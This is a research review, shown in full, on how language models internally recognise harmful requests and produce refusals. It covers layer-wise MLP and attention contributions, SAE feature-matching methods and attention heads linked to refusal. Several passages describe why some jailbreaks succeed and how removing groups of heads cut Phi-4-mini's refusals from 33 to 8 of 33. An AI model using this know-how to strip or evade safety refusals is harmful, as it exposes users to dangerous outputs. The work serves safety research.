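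The stronger writing is therefore the more reliable finding, and the layers where it occurs depend on the input's format. This fits Zhao and colleagues' evidence that part of the refusal signal forms at the template tokens.

Applying the final step early also makes any curve harder to interpret, because that step converts the last layer's output into words, and earlier layers may represent the same information in another form. A tendency to refuse could already be present in the middle of the model but register as "writing" only when a later layer converts it into the form that the final step uses. Weng and colleagues repeated the analysis with three other pairs of word lists, and chat training still increased MLP writing in every case. This shows that the result does not depend on the choice of words, but it does not rule out that earlier layers represent refusal in a form the final step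 misses.

### Testing the link by restoring MLP updates

Weng and colleagues tested whether attention updates affect refusal through later MLPs. Using a matched pair of prompts, they ran the harmless one but replaced its attention updates at selected layers with those from the harmful prompt. This usually raised the final refusal score. They then repeated the run with the same replacements, but reset the MLP updates at selected later layers to their values from the normal run on the harmless prompt.

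Suppose the refusal score is −4 in the normal run, +1 after replacing the attention updates, and −3 after restoring the MLP updates as well. Replacing the attention updates raises the score by 5 and restoring the MLP updates lowers it by 4, so restoring the MLP updates blocks 80 per cent of the effect. The researchers also did the reverse, inserting attention updates from the harmless prompt into the run on the harmful one.

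As a control, they restored the same number of MLP updates at randomly chosen later layers. The table shows the share of the effect that each version blocked.

| Model | Attention updates inserted | Selected MLPs restored | Random later MLPs restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | harmful into harmless | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmful into harmless | 65% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | harmless into harmful | 69% | 30% |
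| Gemma4-12B | harmful into harmless | 82% | 74% |
| Gemma4-12B | harmless into harmful | 87% | 84% |

Restoring the selected MLPs always blocked more than restoring random ones, but the difference was small in Gemma. The effect seems to spread over many late MLPs, not just the selected ones. In a fourth model, Qwen3.5-9B, restoring the selected MLPs blocked only 19 and 11 per cent.

Another control suggests that the kind of later update restored matters. On new prompt pairs, the researchers restored either the MLP or the attention updates at the same later layers. Restoring the MLP updates blocked between 27 and 83 per cent of the effect in the three models in the table. Restoring the attention updates blocked at most 19 per cent, and in two models it made the effect larger.

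Gemma's replies changed too. It normally refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts, but it refused 58 when given the attention updates from harmful prompts, and 16 after the researchers restored the MLPs. In Qwen3.5-9B, the corresponding counts were 29, 29 and 31, so neither step had much effect on behaviour. There is good evidence for the route from attention through later MLPs in some models, but the route may not exist in every model.

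If recognition and refusal writing can fail separately, measuring both should help explain why a particular jailbreak works. Weng and colleagues' detector gives each prompt a recognition score from the attention updates and a writing score from the MLP updates. Jailbreaks that hide the request inside another task had the lowest recognition scores and succeeded most often. Some automatically generated jailbreaks had higher recognition scores but still had low writing scores. Harmless requests that the models wrongly refused had higher recognition scores than those they answered, and generally higher writing scores.

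The researchers used both scores to decide whether to add a reminder about safety, a reminder about helpfulness, both or neither. Across eight models, the success rate of jailbreaks that had mostly worked before fell from 96 to 35 per cent, and the refusal rate for harmless requests that had previously been refused fell from 89 to 56 per cent. Always adding the safety reminder lowered attack success further, to 30 per cent, but left wrongful refusals at 85 per cent. Averaged over jailbreaks, ordinary requests and previously refused harmless requests, the error rate was 30 per cent with both scores, 38 per cent with the recognition score alone and 35 per cent with the writing score alone. The two scores therefore contain partly different information, though this doesn't confirm what either one represents.

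### Following the signals through a reasoning model's output

A reasoning model generates a long passage of working before its visible answer, so researchers can follow the signals across tokens as well as layers. Weng and colleagues did this in six Qwen models. Probes could distinguish harmful from harmless requests at every position tested, though less well in the middle of the reasoning. The MLPs added only weakly to the refusal signal a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the reasoning. At the position that predicts the first token of the answer, their contribution, summed over the layers, jumped to a median of 16.8. The median there was 13.9 with reasoning switched off, so the jump does not depend on the reasoning.

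This evidence suggests that a model can represent a request as harmful throughout its reasoning but produce the refusal signal only when the answer starts. However, the score compares words that typically begin a reply, such as an apology or "Here is". These words are unlikely in the middle of the reasoning, so the score could stay low there even if the model's activity already made a refusal almost certain. The alternative word lists have the same problem because their words also come from the openings of replies.

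In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to predict refusal and applied it to each token of a model's reasoning. In several models with poor safety records, the predicted probability of refusal rose and then levelled off at values comparable to those of safer models. It then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer, which are fixed markers that close the reasoning. Models that performed well on safety tests showed little or no drop.

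Yin and colleagues conclude that the unsafe models intend to refuse until the end, when something suppresses that intention. They attribute the drop to a small set of attention heads, and report that disabling 3 per cent of heads brought attack success rates below 10 per cent. They also selected safety-training examples by the size of the drop, and achieved similar improvements with less than 2 per cent of the usual data. This suggests the drop is relevant to the models' behaviour, whatever the probe measures.

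"Intention to refuse" is still a doubtful label for the earlier plateau. Yin and colleagues trained the probe on refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones, so harmfulness and refusal varied together. During the reasoning, the probe could be responding to harmful subject matter rather than to an intention to refuse. It could also be less accurate on those tokens, because they trained it on the final token of each text and applied it to tokens in the middle.

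The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other. One measures how likely certain opening words are, and the other uses a probe that may partly detect harm. They also examined different models. The sharpest drops occurred in models that often answered harmful requests, and the Qwen3 model that Yin and colleagues tested showed little or no drop. Researchers could test whether the plateau represents harm or refusal by training the probe on mismatched cases like those Zhao and colleagues used.

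### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can pick up a signal left over from earlier processing, so a high, flat curve over the later layers does not show that any later component uses that signal.

Even a component that does use it may combine it with something else. Suppose an MLP neuron pushes towards refusal with strength

max(0, h − f)

where h is the strength of the harmfulness signal and f that of a signal for fiction. A direct harmful request might have h = 3 and f = 0, so the neuron contributes 3. If the same request comes as part of a story, h might still be 3 but f might also be 3, and the neuron contributes nothing. A probe for h gives the same reading both times. Real models are certainly more complicated, but the example shows how refusal can disappear without any change in the harmfulness signal.

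Li and Harris (2026), in *SafeDepth*, provide experimental evidence for such a gap. They studied models that skip some layers for some tokens to save computation. On one set of adversarial prompts, an ordinary Llama-3-8B model gave harmful answers 8 per cent of the time, and a layer-skipping version called FlexiDepth did so 42 per cent of the time. Restoring the skipped layers only while the model processed the prompt reduced FlexiDepth's rate to 10 per cent, whereas restoring them only while it generated the answer reduced the rate to 36 per cent. Much of the computation that prevents harmful answers therefore seems to happen before the model begins its reply.

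In a further test, FlexiDepth gave harmful answers half the time. Restoring one skipped layer during prompt processing reduced that rate to 22 per cent for some layers and had no effect for others. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of only 32 prompts, so small differences between layers mean little.

Li and Harris then trained a linear probe at each layer on the last token of the prompt. The probe halfway through the model had an AUROC of 0.946 on new prompts. Yet the model gave harmful answers to 62 of 200 harmful prompts even though a probe at a somewhat later layer classified those 62 as dangerous. A lack of information about harm alone cannot explain why the model failed to refuse them.

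One experiment tested whether later computation affects the outcome by having the model either execute or skip a single later layer. In one example, the model refused to write a fake news report about a government disaster when it executed the layer, but wrote the report when it skipped that layer. The probe read the middle layer, which comes before the layer that was varied, so its reading was the same in both runs.

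Such reversals were rare. Skipping one layer turned a refusal into a harmful answer in six cases, and executing a skipped layer turned a harmful answer into a refusal in one. Another 170 refusals did not change, which makes it less likely that skipping a layer simply damages the model's ability to refuse. The six reversals show that a readable harmfulness signal does not guarantee refusal, but they are too few to identify which later layers matter most.

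One example suggests that activations in the middle of the model influence refusal. Li and Harris took a request for a tutorial on repairing security flaws and replaced its last-token activation, halfway through the model, with the activation from a request for a tutorial on exploiting them. The model's response opened with a refusal to provide tutorials, followed by an outline of how to repair the flaws. A random replacement of the same size did not produce this opening.

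## Deciding whether features in two layers are the same feature

A researcher who trains a probe at every layer uses the same labelled prompts each time, so she knows what every probe should detect. SAE features have no such labels to match them across layers. Each layer usually has its own SAE, and separate training runs number their features in an arbitrary order, so feature 1,042 might respond to harmful requests at layer 10 and to French verbs at layer 11. The layer 11 counterpart of the harmful-request feature, if there is one, could be feature 7,310, or two features that each respond to some of those requests.

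Any statement that a harmfulness feature persists, fades or first appears at some layer depends on a rule for deciding when features in different layers are the same. Researchers either match features after training, by comparing their weights or activity, or train one dictionary for several layers, which makes matching unnecessary.

### Matching by weights

Every SAE feature has a decoder vector, the direction it contributes to the reconstruction when it is active. All layers add to the same residual stream, so decoder vectors from different layers have the same number of entries and we can compare them directly. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, used this to build an early matching method, SAE Match. It reorders one layer's dictionary to line up with another's as closely as possible:

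choose the pairing P that minimises Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎‖²

Here dᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at the earlier layer, and d′ₚ₍ᵢ₎ is the decoder vector of its partner at the later layer. Every feature gets exactly one partner. For vectors of length one, the squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine, so the best pairing has the highest total cosine similarity.

Vector length matters too, because the residual stream grows as it passes through the model. The SAEs in this study keep a feature at zero until its input exceeds a learned threshold θ, and these thresholds rise with the size of the stream. Balagansky and colleagues therefore multiply each decoder vector by its threshold and divide the encoder weights by the same number. This step, which they call folding, leaves the SAE's output unchanged. Suppose a feature has a threshold of 2. One candidate match points in exactly the same direction but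 has a threshold of 3, so its squared distance from the feature after folding is (3 − 2)² = 1. Another has a cosine similarity of 0.9 with the feature and a threshold of 2, so its squared distance is 4 × (2 − 1.8) = 0.8, which makes it the closer match.

In tests on the 26-layer Gemma 2 2B model, folding lowered the error between matched features. This was almost guaranteed because the researchers calculated the error from folded weights, which is the same quantity that folded matching minimises. In a more independent test, a language model compared short descriptions of the matched features and rated the folded matches as more similar. But some of the same researchers later compared results on one pair of layers and found that folding made almost no difference to which features were matched. The error is useful only for ranking matches within one pair of layers, because the scale of the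 weights differs between pairs.

The language model rated almost no feature pairs as having the same meaning before layer 10. The share rose from there, and features followed from layers 10, 12 and 20 stayed recognisably similar for about five layers. Part of the early failure came from the SAEs, so these results don't show that stable concepts form around layer 10. The average number of features active at once varied between 59 and 141 in the first five SAEs, but only between 68 and 83 in the next twenty. When Balagansky and colleagues chose SAEs with more even numbers, matched features predicted the next layer's activations better.

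They also used the matches to skip a layer, by encoding the residual stream with one layer's SAE, renumbering its features according to the matches, and decoding with the next layer's SAE. After layer 10, this did little damage to the model's predictions. But at best it did as well as simply keeping the old layer's reconstruction, with no matching, so the result is weak evidence that the matches are right.

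### Tracing where a feature came from

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the requirement that every feature have exactly one partner. They start with a feature in the residual stream after a layer and look for the most similar decoder vector in three places: the stream before that layer, the MLP update and the attention update. The highest cosine similarity in each place gives a score, and the scores suggest the feature's origin:

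- Carried over: high for the earlier stream, low for both updates.
- Transformed: high for the earlier stream and for at least one update.
- Newly made: low for the earlier stream, high for at least one update.
- Unexplained: low everywhere.

A small hypothetical table shows how much the matching rule matters. The rows are features at layer 10, the columns are features at layer 11, and the entries are cosine similarities.

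| Layer 10 | Layer 11, feature 1 | Layer 11, feature 2 | Layer 11, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Violence | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cooking | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Feature flow takes the highest entry in each column. It traces features 1 and 2 to "harmful requests", which seems to have split in two, and leaves "violence" with no successor. One-to-one matching chooses the set of pairs with the highest total similarity. If "harmful requests" is matched to feature 1, "violence" can add at most 0.30, for a total of 0.90 + 0.30 + 0.25 = 1.45. Matching "harmful requests" to feature 2 and "violence" to feature 1 gives a higher total of 0.80 + 0.85 + 0.25 = 1.90, so this method traces feature 1 to "violence". Both methods match "cooking" to feature 3, although the two vectors are about 75 degrees apart. A minimum similarity such as 0.5 would leave them unmatched.

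Without a minimum similarity for matches, a chain of best matches continues through every layer, even where the best match is poor. Laptev and colleagues traced a particle-physics feature in Gemma back from layer 24 and found plausible ancestors most of the way, but the match at layer 0 was a feature described as indicating neglect or care in family relationships.

Laptev and colleagues vary their thresholds for "high" and "low" similarity by layer, which blurs the categories. At layer 7, the physics feature had a similarity of 0.82 to an MLP feature and 0.30 to the earlier residual stream. At layer 17, the similarities were 0.79 and 0.48. Laptev and colleagues describe both as transformed features, but in some of their steering experiments they cut a chain wherever the similarity to the earlier stream fell below 0.5. Under that cutoff, both features would count as newly made.

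A feature and its matched predecessor can have similar vectors without being active together. In one test, the largest group of features had no matched predecessor active at the same time. In another, removing a predecessor from the model's activations switched off the later feature far more often when that predecessor was the most similar one than when it was picked at random from the five most similar, so the similarity ranking does contain causal information. Often, however, the later feature stayed active after every known predecessor was removed.

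The steering experiment tested whether the extra features in a chain are useful. Starting from ten features related to advanced physics, Laptev and colleagues collected their relatives at other layers and suppressed them while the model continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics. Another language model rated each 96-token continuation from 0 to 5 for scientific content and for coherence. The overall score was

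(1 − scientific content) × coherence

with both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A text with a content rating of 0.2 and a coherence of 0.9 would score 0.72. Suppressing features across several layers beat suppressing only the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention. When they instead promoted themes such as weddings, religion and anger, steering at many layers usually strengthened the theme but could make the text less coherent. The researchers had also read through the chains and kept the features whose descriptions fitted, so the improvement is partly due to human selection.

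### Matching by activity

Decoder vectors show what a feature adds to the reconstruction, but they don't show when it is active. The alternative is to run the same text through the model, record the activity of every feature at every token, and calculate the correlation between feature u at one layer and feature v at another:

r(u, v) = Σₜ (uₜ − ū)(vₜ − v̄) / √(Σₜ (uₜ − ū)² × Σₜ (vₜ − v̄)²)

where uₜ and vₜ are the activities at token t, and ū and v̄ are their averages. A value of 1 means that the two rise and fall together exactly. This works even if the model represents the concept along a different direction at each layer, but it needs text in which the feature is active.

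A standard algorithm called Hungarian assignment then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. When the dictionaries are the same size, it gives every feature a partner, even if the match is poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can agree on most partners even when far fewer of those pairs are strongly aligned, so agreement between the two methods does not show that the matches are good. Researchers therefore set an acceptance threshold, and their conclusions depend on it. A claim that a feature first appears at layer 14, for example, may reflect the threshold as much as the model. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) required a correlation of 0.95 and found that more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, rising to 80 per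 cent in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues, using cosine similarity, concluded that the later layers mostly carry existing features forward.

Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, used activity matching to follow features through training. They took seven saved versions of two small Pythia models, from random initial weights to the end of training, and trained SAEs at four layers of each version. At each layer, they matched features between consecutive versions over 20,000 token positions and accepted pairs with a correlation of at least 0.5. This threshold is lenient, because at 0.5 one feature's activity accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other's.

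About fifty features in each model persisted through most of training. Their activity patterns had largely settled by step 1,000 of 143,000, when their decoder vectors still had little similarity to the final ones, so matching features by their weights would have missed this continuity. Removing these features together harmed the model's predictions more than removing a similar number of less persistent ones. The difference was clear in the larger model but less certain in the smaller one, where the margins of error overlap.

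A match between two saved versions of a model shows that the same layer still responds to the same text after more training, whereas a match between two layers of one model shows that a signal survived or reappeared after further computation. A feature could persist throughout training at layer 5 and have no counterpart at layer 8. Stecher and colleagues connect features across layers with a looser test, linking a broad feature to a narrower one when the broad feature is active on enough of the tokens that activate the narrower one. Such a link shows that one activation pattern largely contains the other, which isn't enough to make them the same feature.

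The result is still relevant to whether safety mechanisms survive further training. Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning rotates decoder vectors while leaving activity patterns intact, but they did not test this. If they are right, someone who compared only the vectors before and after fine-tuning could report that a refusal feature had disappeared when it had only changed direction.

### Training one dictionary for several layers

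A crosscoder avoids matching by learning features for several layers together. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, define it as follows, with aˡ the activation at layer l:

f = ReLU(Σₗ Eˡ aˡ + b)

âˡ = Dˡ f + cˡ

The first line adds up evidence from all the layers, sets negative values to zero, and produces one list of feature strengths f. The second uses that list to reconstruct each layer separately. Eˡ and Dˡ are the encoder and decoder weights for layer l, and b and cˡ are constants. Training minimises

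Σₗ ‖aˡ − âˡ‖² + Σᵢ fᵢ Σₗ ‖Dˡᵢ‖

where Dˡᵢ is the decoder vector of feature i at layer l. This extends the SAE objective to several layers, with a larger penalty for features that write strongly to many of them. A feature keeps one number throughout the model but can have a different decoder vector at each layer. (The same design works over time: *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) uses crosscoders to follow features across saved versions of a model in training.)

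Lindsey and colleagues compared a crosscoder with 18 separate SAEs on an 18-layer model. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a lower loss, which suggests that the separate SAEs had learned many features more than once. But the crosscoder needed about twice the training computation to reach the same loss. Most features were strongest at one layer and faded gradually on either side. Their decoder vectors were much more similar across layers than expected by chance, but they still drifted substantially, and some features changed direction quickly while remaining strong.

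A crosscoder gives a feature the same number in every layer, but this does not guarantee that it is the same feature in each. *fmxcoders* (2026) found that, in standard crosscoders, only one or two layers effectively determine a typical feature's activity, even though its decoder vectors are spread evenly over the layers. A modified design that hides random layers during training cut the reconstruction error by 25 to 50 per cent in four small models. Its features also detected concepts better than those of separate SAEs, while the features of standard crosscoders did not.

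The basic crosscoder has another drawback for our purpose. It calculates a feature's activity from all layers together, including the late ones, so that activity can't show when the model first represented something. A cross-layer transcoder reads from one layer only. It imitates the model's MLPs:

zₗ = σ(Eₗ hₗ + bₗ)

m̂ₖ = Σₗ≤ₖ Dₗ→ₖ zₗ + cₖ

Here hₗ is the input to the MLP at layer l, σ is a function that sets most entries to zero, and zₗ lists the strengths of the features read at that layer. The predicted MLP output at layer k, m̂ₖ, is the sum of contributions from features read at layer k or earlier. The matrix Dₗ→ₖ determines what the features from layer l contribute at layer k. A harmfulness feature that several MLPs reinforce can therefore be one feature instead of several near-duplicates, which makes it easier to graph how features influence one another.

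Cross-layer transcoders are large, and their reconstructions are imperfect. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained one on a 16-layer Llama model with about one billion parameters. It has 65,536 features per layer, or just over a million in all. If every feature writes to its own layer and all later ones, the decoder consists of 136 matrices with about 134 million entries each. The total is roughly 18 billion entries, many times the number of parameters in the model. Draye and colleagues report that their transcoders explain about 70 to 80 per cent of the variance in what they reconstruct. They trained the Llama one on general web text, so the figure is weak evidence of how well it reconstructs the response to a harmful request. The method also does not reconstruct the attention updates, which best distinguished harmful prompts from harmless ones in Weng and colleagues'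 experiments.

Both designs also assume that the ratio between a feature's contributions at two layers is the same for every prompt, because the feature has one strength per token and its decoder vectors are fixed after training. For example, if the decoder vectors have lengths of 1 at layer 10 and 0.5 at layer 20, a strength of 4 always gives contributions of 4 and 2. This assumption should be questioned in a robustness test. If a jailbreak leaves the harmfulness signal intact at layer 10 but erases it by layer 20, this feature alone can't represent the loss, which will show up in other features or in the reconstruction error. Separate dictionaries may therefore be safer for studying where a signal fails under attack, even though their features then have to be matched.

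### How matches go wrong, and how to catch it

A feature that persists from one layer to another can seem to vanish if it splits into several narrower ones. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) worked out an idealised case in which the original feature's activity divides cleanly among the parts. Their similarity measure is close to correlation for features that are rarely active. With n equal parts, the original has a similarity of √(1/n) to each, which is 0.71 for two parts, 0.50 for four and 0.45 for five. At a threshold of 0.5, a harmfulness feature that split equally into five kinds of harm would therefore have no match. To check for splitting, one can add up the activities of the candidate parts and compare the sum with the original feature's activity. In a clean split, the two are identical.

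Features can also merge between layers. If separate features for violence and drugs lead into one general feature, one-to-one matching connects at most one of them to it, so the other appears to end. Researchers can test for a merger by allowing several earlier features to match the same later feature, then removing each earlier feature in turn on prompts about its own topic. If the two have merged, the general feature should weaken both times. The choice between calling the result a merger and calling it a new feature computed from two old ones is partly a matter of wording. Yeo and colleagues' finding that topic-specific harm features help activate shared refusal features could fit either description.

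Rotation can make a feature hard to match between distant layers. Suppose a feature turns by 20 degrees at each layer, always in the same plane. Neighbouring vectors have a cosine of 0.94, so each step looks like a match, but after five layers the vector has turned by 100 degrees and the cosine is −0.17. Comparing the first and last vectors directly would suggest that the feature had disappeared, even if it still responded to the same text. Chaining matches between neighbouring layers avoids this problem but accumulates mistakes. If each link is right nine times out of ten and the errors are independent, all the links in a ten-link chain are right only 35 per cent of the time. Balagansky and colleagues found that chained matches agreed well with direct ones between nearby layers and then diverged. A long chain can be checked by comparing the activity of its first and last features on the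 same text. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* (2026) bases a matching method on a similar idea, because weight matching becomes less accurate over many layers.

Two features whose decoder vectors have a high cosine similarity can also do different things. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that the similarity of two decoder vectors does not limit how often the features are active together. One feature might respond only to harmful requests in English and another only to harmful requests in French, even though both write the same vector. Conversely, two features could always be active together but write perpendicular vectors. Researchers can check for such differences by removing each feature, recording how the model's logits change, and comparing the changes. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026), a study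 of separately trained SAEs on an image model, recommends reporting both how many matched pairs pass such an output test and how many have a high cosine.

Even the output test can give a false match when the features come from different layers. If a harmfulness feature at layer 10 affects the output only by activating a refusal feature at layer 20, removing either one changes the logits in much the same way, so the two would pass as the same feature even though one causes the other.

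### Matching refusal features

None of these experiments on matching or shared dictionaries set out to follow a harmfulness or refusal feature through the layers. Many could not have done so, because the Pythia models never had chat training and SAE Match used dictionaries trained on the version of Gemma without it. Web text is also a poor place to look for refusal. Stecher and colleagues counted a feature as alive only if it was active on at least 100 of their 20,000 sampled positions (0.5 per cent), and a feature specific to refusing might well be active on fewer.

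Refusal research has mostly avoided the question of whether features in two layers are the same. Researchers usually compute a new difference in means at each layer and treat the resulting directions as one feature because they come from the same prompts. Arditi and colleagues erased one layer's direction at every layer. The success of this test is some evidence that the direction keeps its role throughout the model, but the test could succeed even if the direction mattered only at some layers. Yeo and colleagues linked SAE features by their effects on one another, which is different from showing that two features in different layers are the same.

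Anyone who applies activity matching to refusal will have to choose the prompts carefully. Take 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and suppose the model refuses 98 of the harmful ones and 2 of the harmless ones. Feature A, at an early layer, is active exactly when the request is harmful. Feature B, at a later layer, is active exactly when the model is about to refuse. The correlation between them is

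(98 × 98 − 2 × 2) / (100 × 100) = 0.96

which passes even the strict threshold of 0.95. The researcher would conclude that one feature persists from the early layer to the later one, and she would miss the step from recognising harm to refusing. Adding 50 harmful requests that the model answers and 50 harmless ones that it refuses lowers the correlation to (98 × 98 − 52 × 52) / (150 × 150) = 0.31, and the two features no longer match.

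## Finding the components that turn recognition into refusal

If one feature tracks whether a request is harmful and a feature at a later layer tracks whether the model will refuse it, some component between them must connect the two. There are many candidates. Qwen3-8B, a mid-sized open chat model, has 1,152 attention heads and 36 MLPs, most of which probably have little to do with refusal.

Some researchers test attention heads by measuring, altering or swapping their outputs. Others draw a graph of the features active on one prompt and trace it back from the first word of the refusal.

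### Pairs of prompts

*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) argues that developers mostly test whether a model represents dangerous concepts and whether it refuses harmful requests. Neither test covers the step in between, which Frank calls routing. *How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) then looks for the attention heads that carry out this step. This second paper is a single-author preprint that first appeared in April and has changed a good deal since.

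Each test compares two prompts with a similar structure. "What happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989?" is a sensitive prompt for a Chinese model, and its control is the same question about the Berlin Wall. A separate set pairs harmful requests with harmless ones of similar form. Each set has 120 pairs. The first version of the paper reported results for nine models. The current version reports a full analysis of three (Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-2B) and results from only some of the tests for nine others, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

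The Qwen3-8B analysis uses the political questions, and the model answers most of them. An automated check found 9 refusals among the 120 answers, while two people working independently counted 22 and 44. Many of the rest were factual, and others were evasive or slanted. The Qwen results therefore concern how censorship shapes answers as well as refusal.

### What each head adds to the output

Frank starts with direct logit attribution. A token's logit depends on how far the final residual stream extends along that token's own vector. The stream is a sum of contributions, so we can calculate how much each head's contribution raises or lowers the logit. (The model rescales the stream before this step, and Frank keeps the scale fixed so that the parts still add up.) For refusal, the calculation uses a difference between vectors:

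score = contribution · (average vector of refusal words − vector of the control answer's first word)

A head that scores 0.9 on the Tiananmen question and 0.2 on the Berlin Wall question has a difference of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. The calculation takes little compute because a single run on each prompt covers every head.

Direct attribution counts only what a head adds directly to the output. Suppose a head adds 0.05 to the refusal score and also writes a vector that makes five later heads add 1.2 each. The total is 0.05 + 5 × 1.2 = 6.05, and direct attribution attributes 0.05 / 6.05, or 0.8 per cent, to the first head. But removing that head would reduce the whole score to zero, because the later heads would add nothing without its vector.

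Frank thinks Qwen3-8B contains a weaker version of this arrangement. A head in the middle of the model, which the paper calls the gate, accounts for less than 1 per cent of the direct attribution, while later heads, called amplifiers, account for much more. The gate ranked between 277th and 314th of the 1,152 heads, depending on how Frank defined the refusal score, so anyone who studied only the top hundred would have missed it.

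### Altering one head at a time

Ablation can find heads that act through other components, because the rest of the model runs again after the change. Frank alters one head's output along a chosen direction while the model processes the sensitive prompt, then measures the likelihood of the answer the model gave to the control prompt. If that answer becomes more likely, the head was helping to steer the model away from an ordinary reply.

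Frank measures this with the average negative log-likelihood per token, which falls as a text becomes more likely. The most influential head in Qwen3-8B lowered it by 0.137, which makes each token of the ordinary answer about 15 per cent more likely. The largest reduction in Phi-4-mini was 1.422, which makes each token about four times as likely.

This test ranked an amplifier first in Qwen3-8B, which is unsurprising because amplifiers add more to the output than the gate does. Testing one head at a time can also underestimate a head's importance if other heads compensate for its loss. The test shows only what happens when a head's signal is missing, so to find out whether the head could start a refusal, the researcher has to put its signal into a run that would otherwise produce an ordinary answer.

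### Swapping activations between prompts

An interchange test does both. The researcher runs the two matched prompts, saves one head's activations from each, and swaps them. Let ℓ be the negative log-likelihood of the ordinary answer. Then:

gap = ℓ(sensitive prompt) − ℓ(control prompt)

necessity = ℓ(sensitive prompt) − ℓ(sensitive prompt with the head's control activation)

sufficiency = ℓ(control prompt with the head's sensitive activation) − ℓ(control prompt)

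Suppose ℓ is 3.0 after the sensitive prompt and 1.0 after the control, so the gap is 2.0. If inserting the control activation into the sensitive run lowers ℓ to 2.9, the head's necessity is 0.1, or 5 per cent of the gap. If inserting the sensitive activation into the control run raises ℓ to 1.06, the head's sufficiency is 0.06, or 3 per cent of the gap.

Setting a head's output to zero can put the model in a state that no text would produce. An interchange test uses activations that the model actually computed, though it inserts them into a different run. Frank treats a head with both necessity and sufficiency as a possible trigger, and a head with necessity but little sufficiency as a possible amplifier. The reasoning is that inserting a trigger's activation should also set off later heads, whereas inserting an amplifier's mostly adds that head's own contribution.

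The three tests rank heads differently because one measures a head's direct output, another measures the effect of removing its signal, and the third measures the effect of moving a signal in either direction. Ablation and interchange put the same head first in only 4 of Frank's 12 models. In Qwen3-8B, Frank ran interchange tests on only the ten heads with the highest ablation scores, so the gate is the strongest candidate among those ten but may not be the strongest in the whole model.

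In the last step, Frank tests whether the amplifiers depend on the gate by removing it and repeating the direct attribution for selected later heads. In Qwen3-8B, five of six heads contributed less, but the sixth contributed more, offsetting about 30 per cent of the others' combined loss. In Phi-4-mini, three of five clearly contributed less, but the one Frank describes as the top amplifier contributed more. In Gemma-2-2B, two of three contributed less. This is reasonable evidence that some later heads depend on the gate, but "amplifier" is a poor description of the heads that contributed more without it.

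### Significant but small

Frank used bootstrap resampling to check whether the rankings depend on particular prompts. The method draws new sets from the original pairs, allowing repeats, and ranks the heads again. The overlap between two lists is the number of heads they share divided by the number that appear in either list. Two lists of ten that share eight heads have an overlap of 8 / 12 = 0.67.

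The first version of the paper reported overlaps of 0.66 for direct attribution, 0.92 for ablation and 1.0 for interchange. The interchange figure was guaranteed, because a test of only ten heads always has the same top ten. The current version omits that figure.

The permutation test is more informative. Frank multiplied the gate's necessity and sufficiency to get one score, then randomly reversed the sign of the effects for each prompt pair and recalculated the score. None of 10,000 random versions reached the real score, even when Frank used each version's highest score among all ten heads. The p-value is about 0.0001, so the gate's effect is very unlikely to be noise.

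The gate's effect is also tiny. In Qwen3-8B, its necessity, the share of the gap between the two prompts that closes when its activation is replaced, is 1.1 per cent. An effect this small can still be highly statistically significant if it is consistent across the 120 pairs. The largest necessity in any of the 12 models was 8.4 per cent, in Gemma-2-2B.

The effect on later heads is similarly modest. Removing the gate in Qwen3-8B suppressed their contributions by 10.5 per cent on average, compared with 3.9 per cent for removing random heads at similar depths. But Frank ran this comparison on only 20 prompt pairs and ten random heads, and removing one of those heads suppressed contributions by 7.7 per cent. The gate had a larger effect than all ten, but an ordinary head would do so by chance one time in eleven.

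MLPs may also matter more than the gate. When Frank swapped outputs between prompts and measured the change along a direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, the most influential MLPs in Qwen3-8B had effects of 5.2 to 8.7, compared with roughly 2 for the gate. This is consistent with Weng and colleagues' evidence that attention affects refusal through later MLPs. Frank has not broken these MLPs down into features, so much of how Qwen3-8B gets from recognition to output is still unexplained.

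To count actual refusals, which none of these measurements do, Frank removed groups of heads from Phi-4-mini. People then labeled the model's answers to harmful requests without knowing which heads were missing.

| Heads removed from Phi-4-mini | Refusals |
|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 |
| The gate | 32 of 33 |
| Five heads in the gate's layer | 30 of 33 |
| Seven heads in a later layer | 30 of 33 |
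| Ten heads across several layers | 8 of 33 |
| An older, mixed group of 26 heads | 14 of 33 |

The model refused almost as often without the gate, so the gate is hardly "necessary" for refusal in the everyday sense of the word. The ten heads across several layers clearly matter as a group. Frank did not remove ten random heads for comparison, but removing the group of 26 had a smaller effect than removing the group of ten, so the number of heads removed can't fully explain the effect. In Gemma-2-2B, removing the selected groups of heads lowered the count only from 30 of 30 to 29 of 30.

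The change in an internal signal also poorly predicted which prompts the model would stop refusing, though it roughly distinguished damaging interventions from harmless ones. Across all the conditions in Phi-4-mini, this change, measured along a direction that separates sensitive from control prompts, had a correlation of 0.43 with refusal. After Frank removed the average differences between conditions, the correlation was −0.09, with a wide margin of error.

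### Other prompts, generations and sizes

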